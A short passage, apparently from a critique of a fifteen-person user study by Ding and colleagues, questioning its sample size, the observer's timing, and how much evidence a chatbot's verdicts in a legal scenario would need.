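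Fifteen people are far too few to show how users in general respond. The observer also chose when to step in, often after a user's trust had already dropped. Ding and colleagues present the work as a test of the software and conclude that the next version should start from evidence about the task at hand or give no verdict until it has some. That would take a lot of evidence, because the chatbot in the legal scenario reacted to any gap above 0.06, which is about the margin of error of a spot check with 200 labeled cases.
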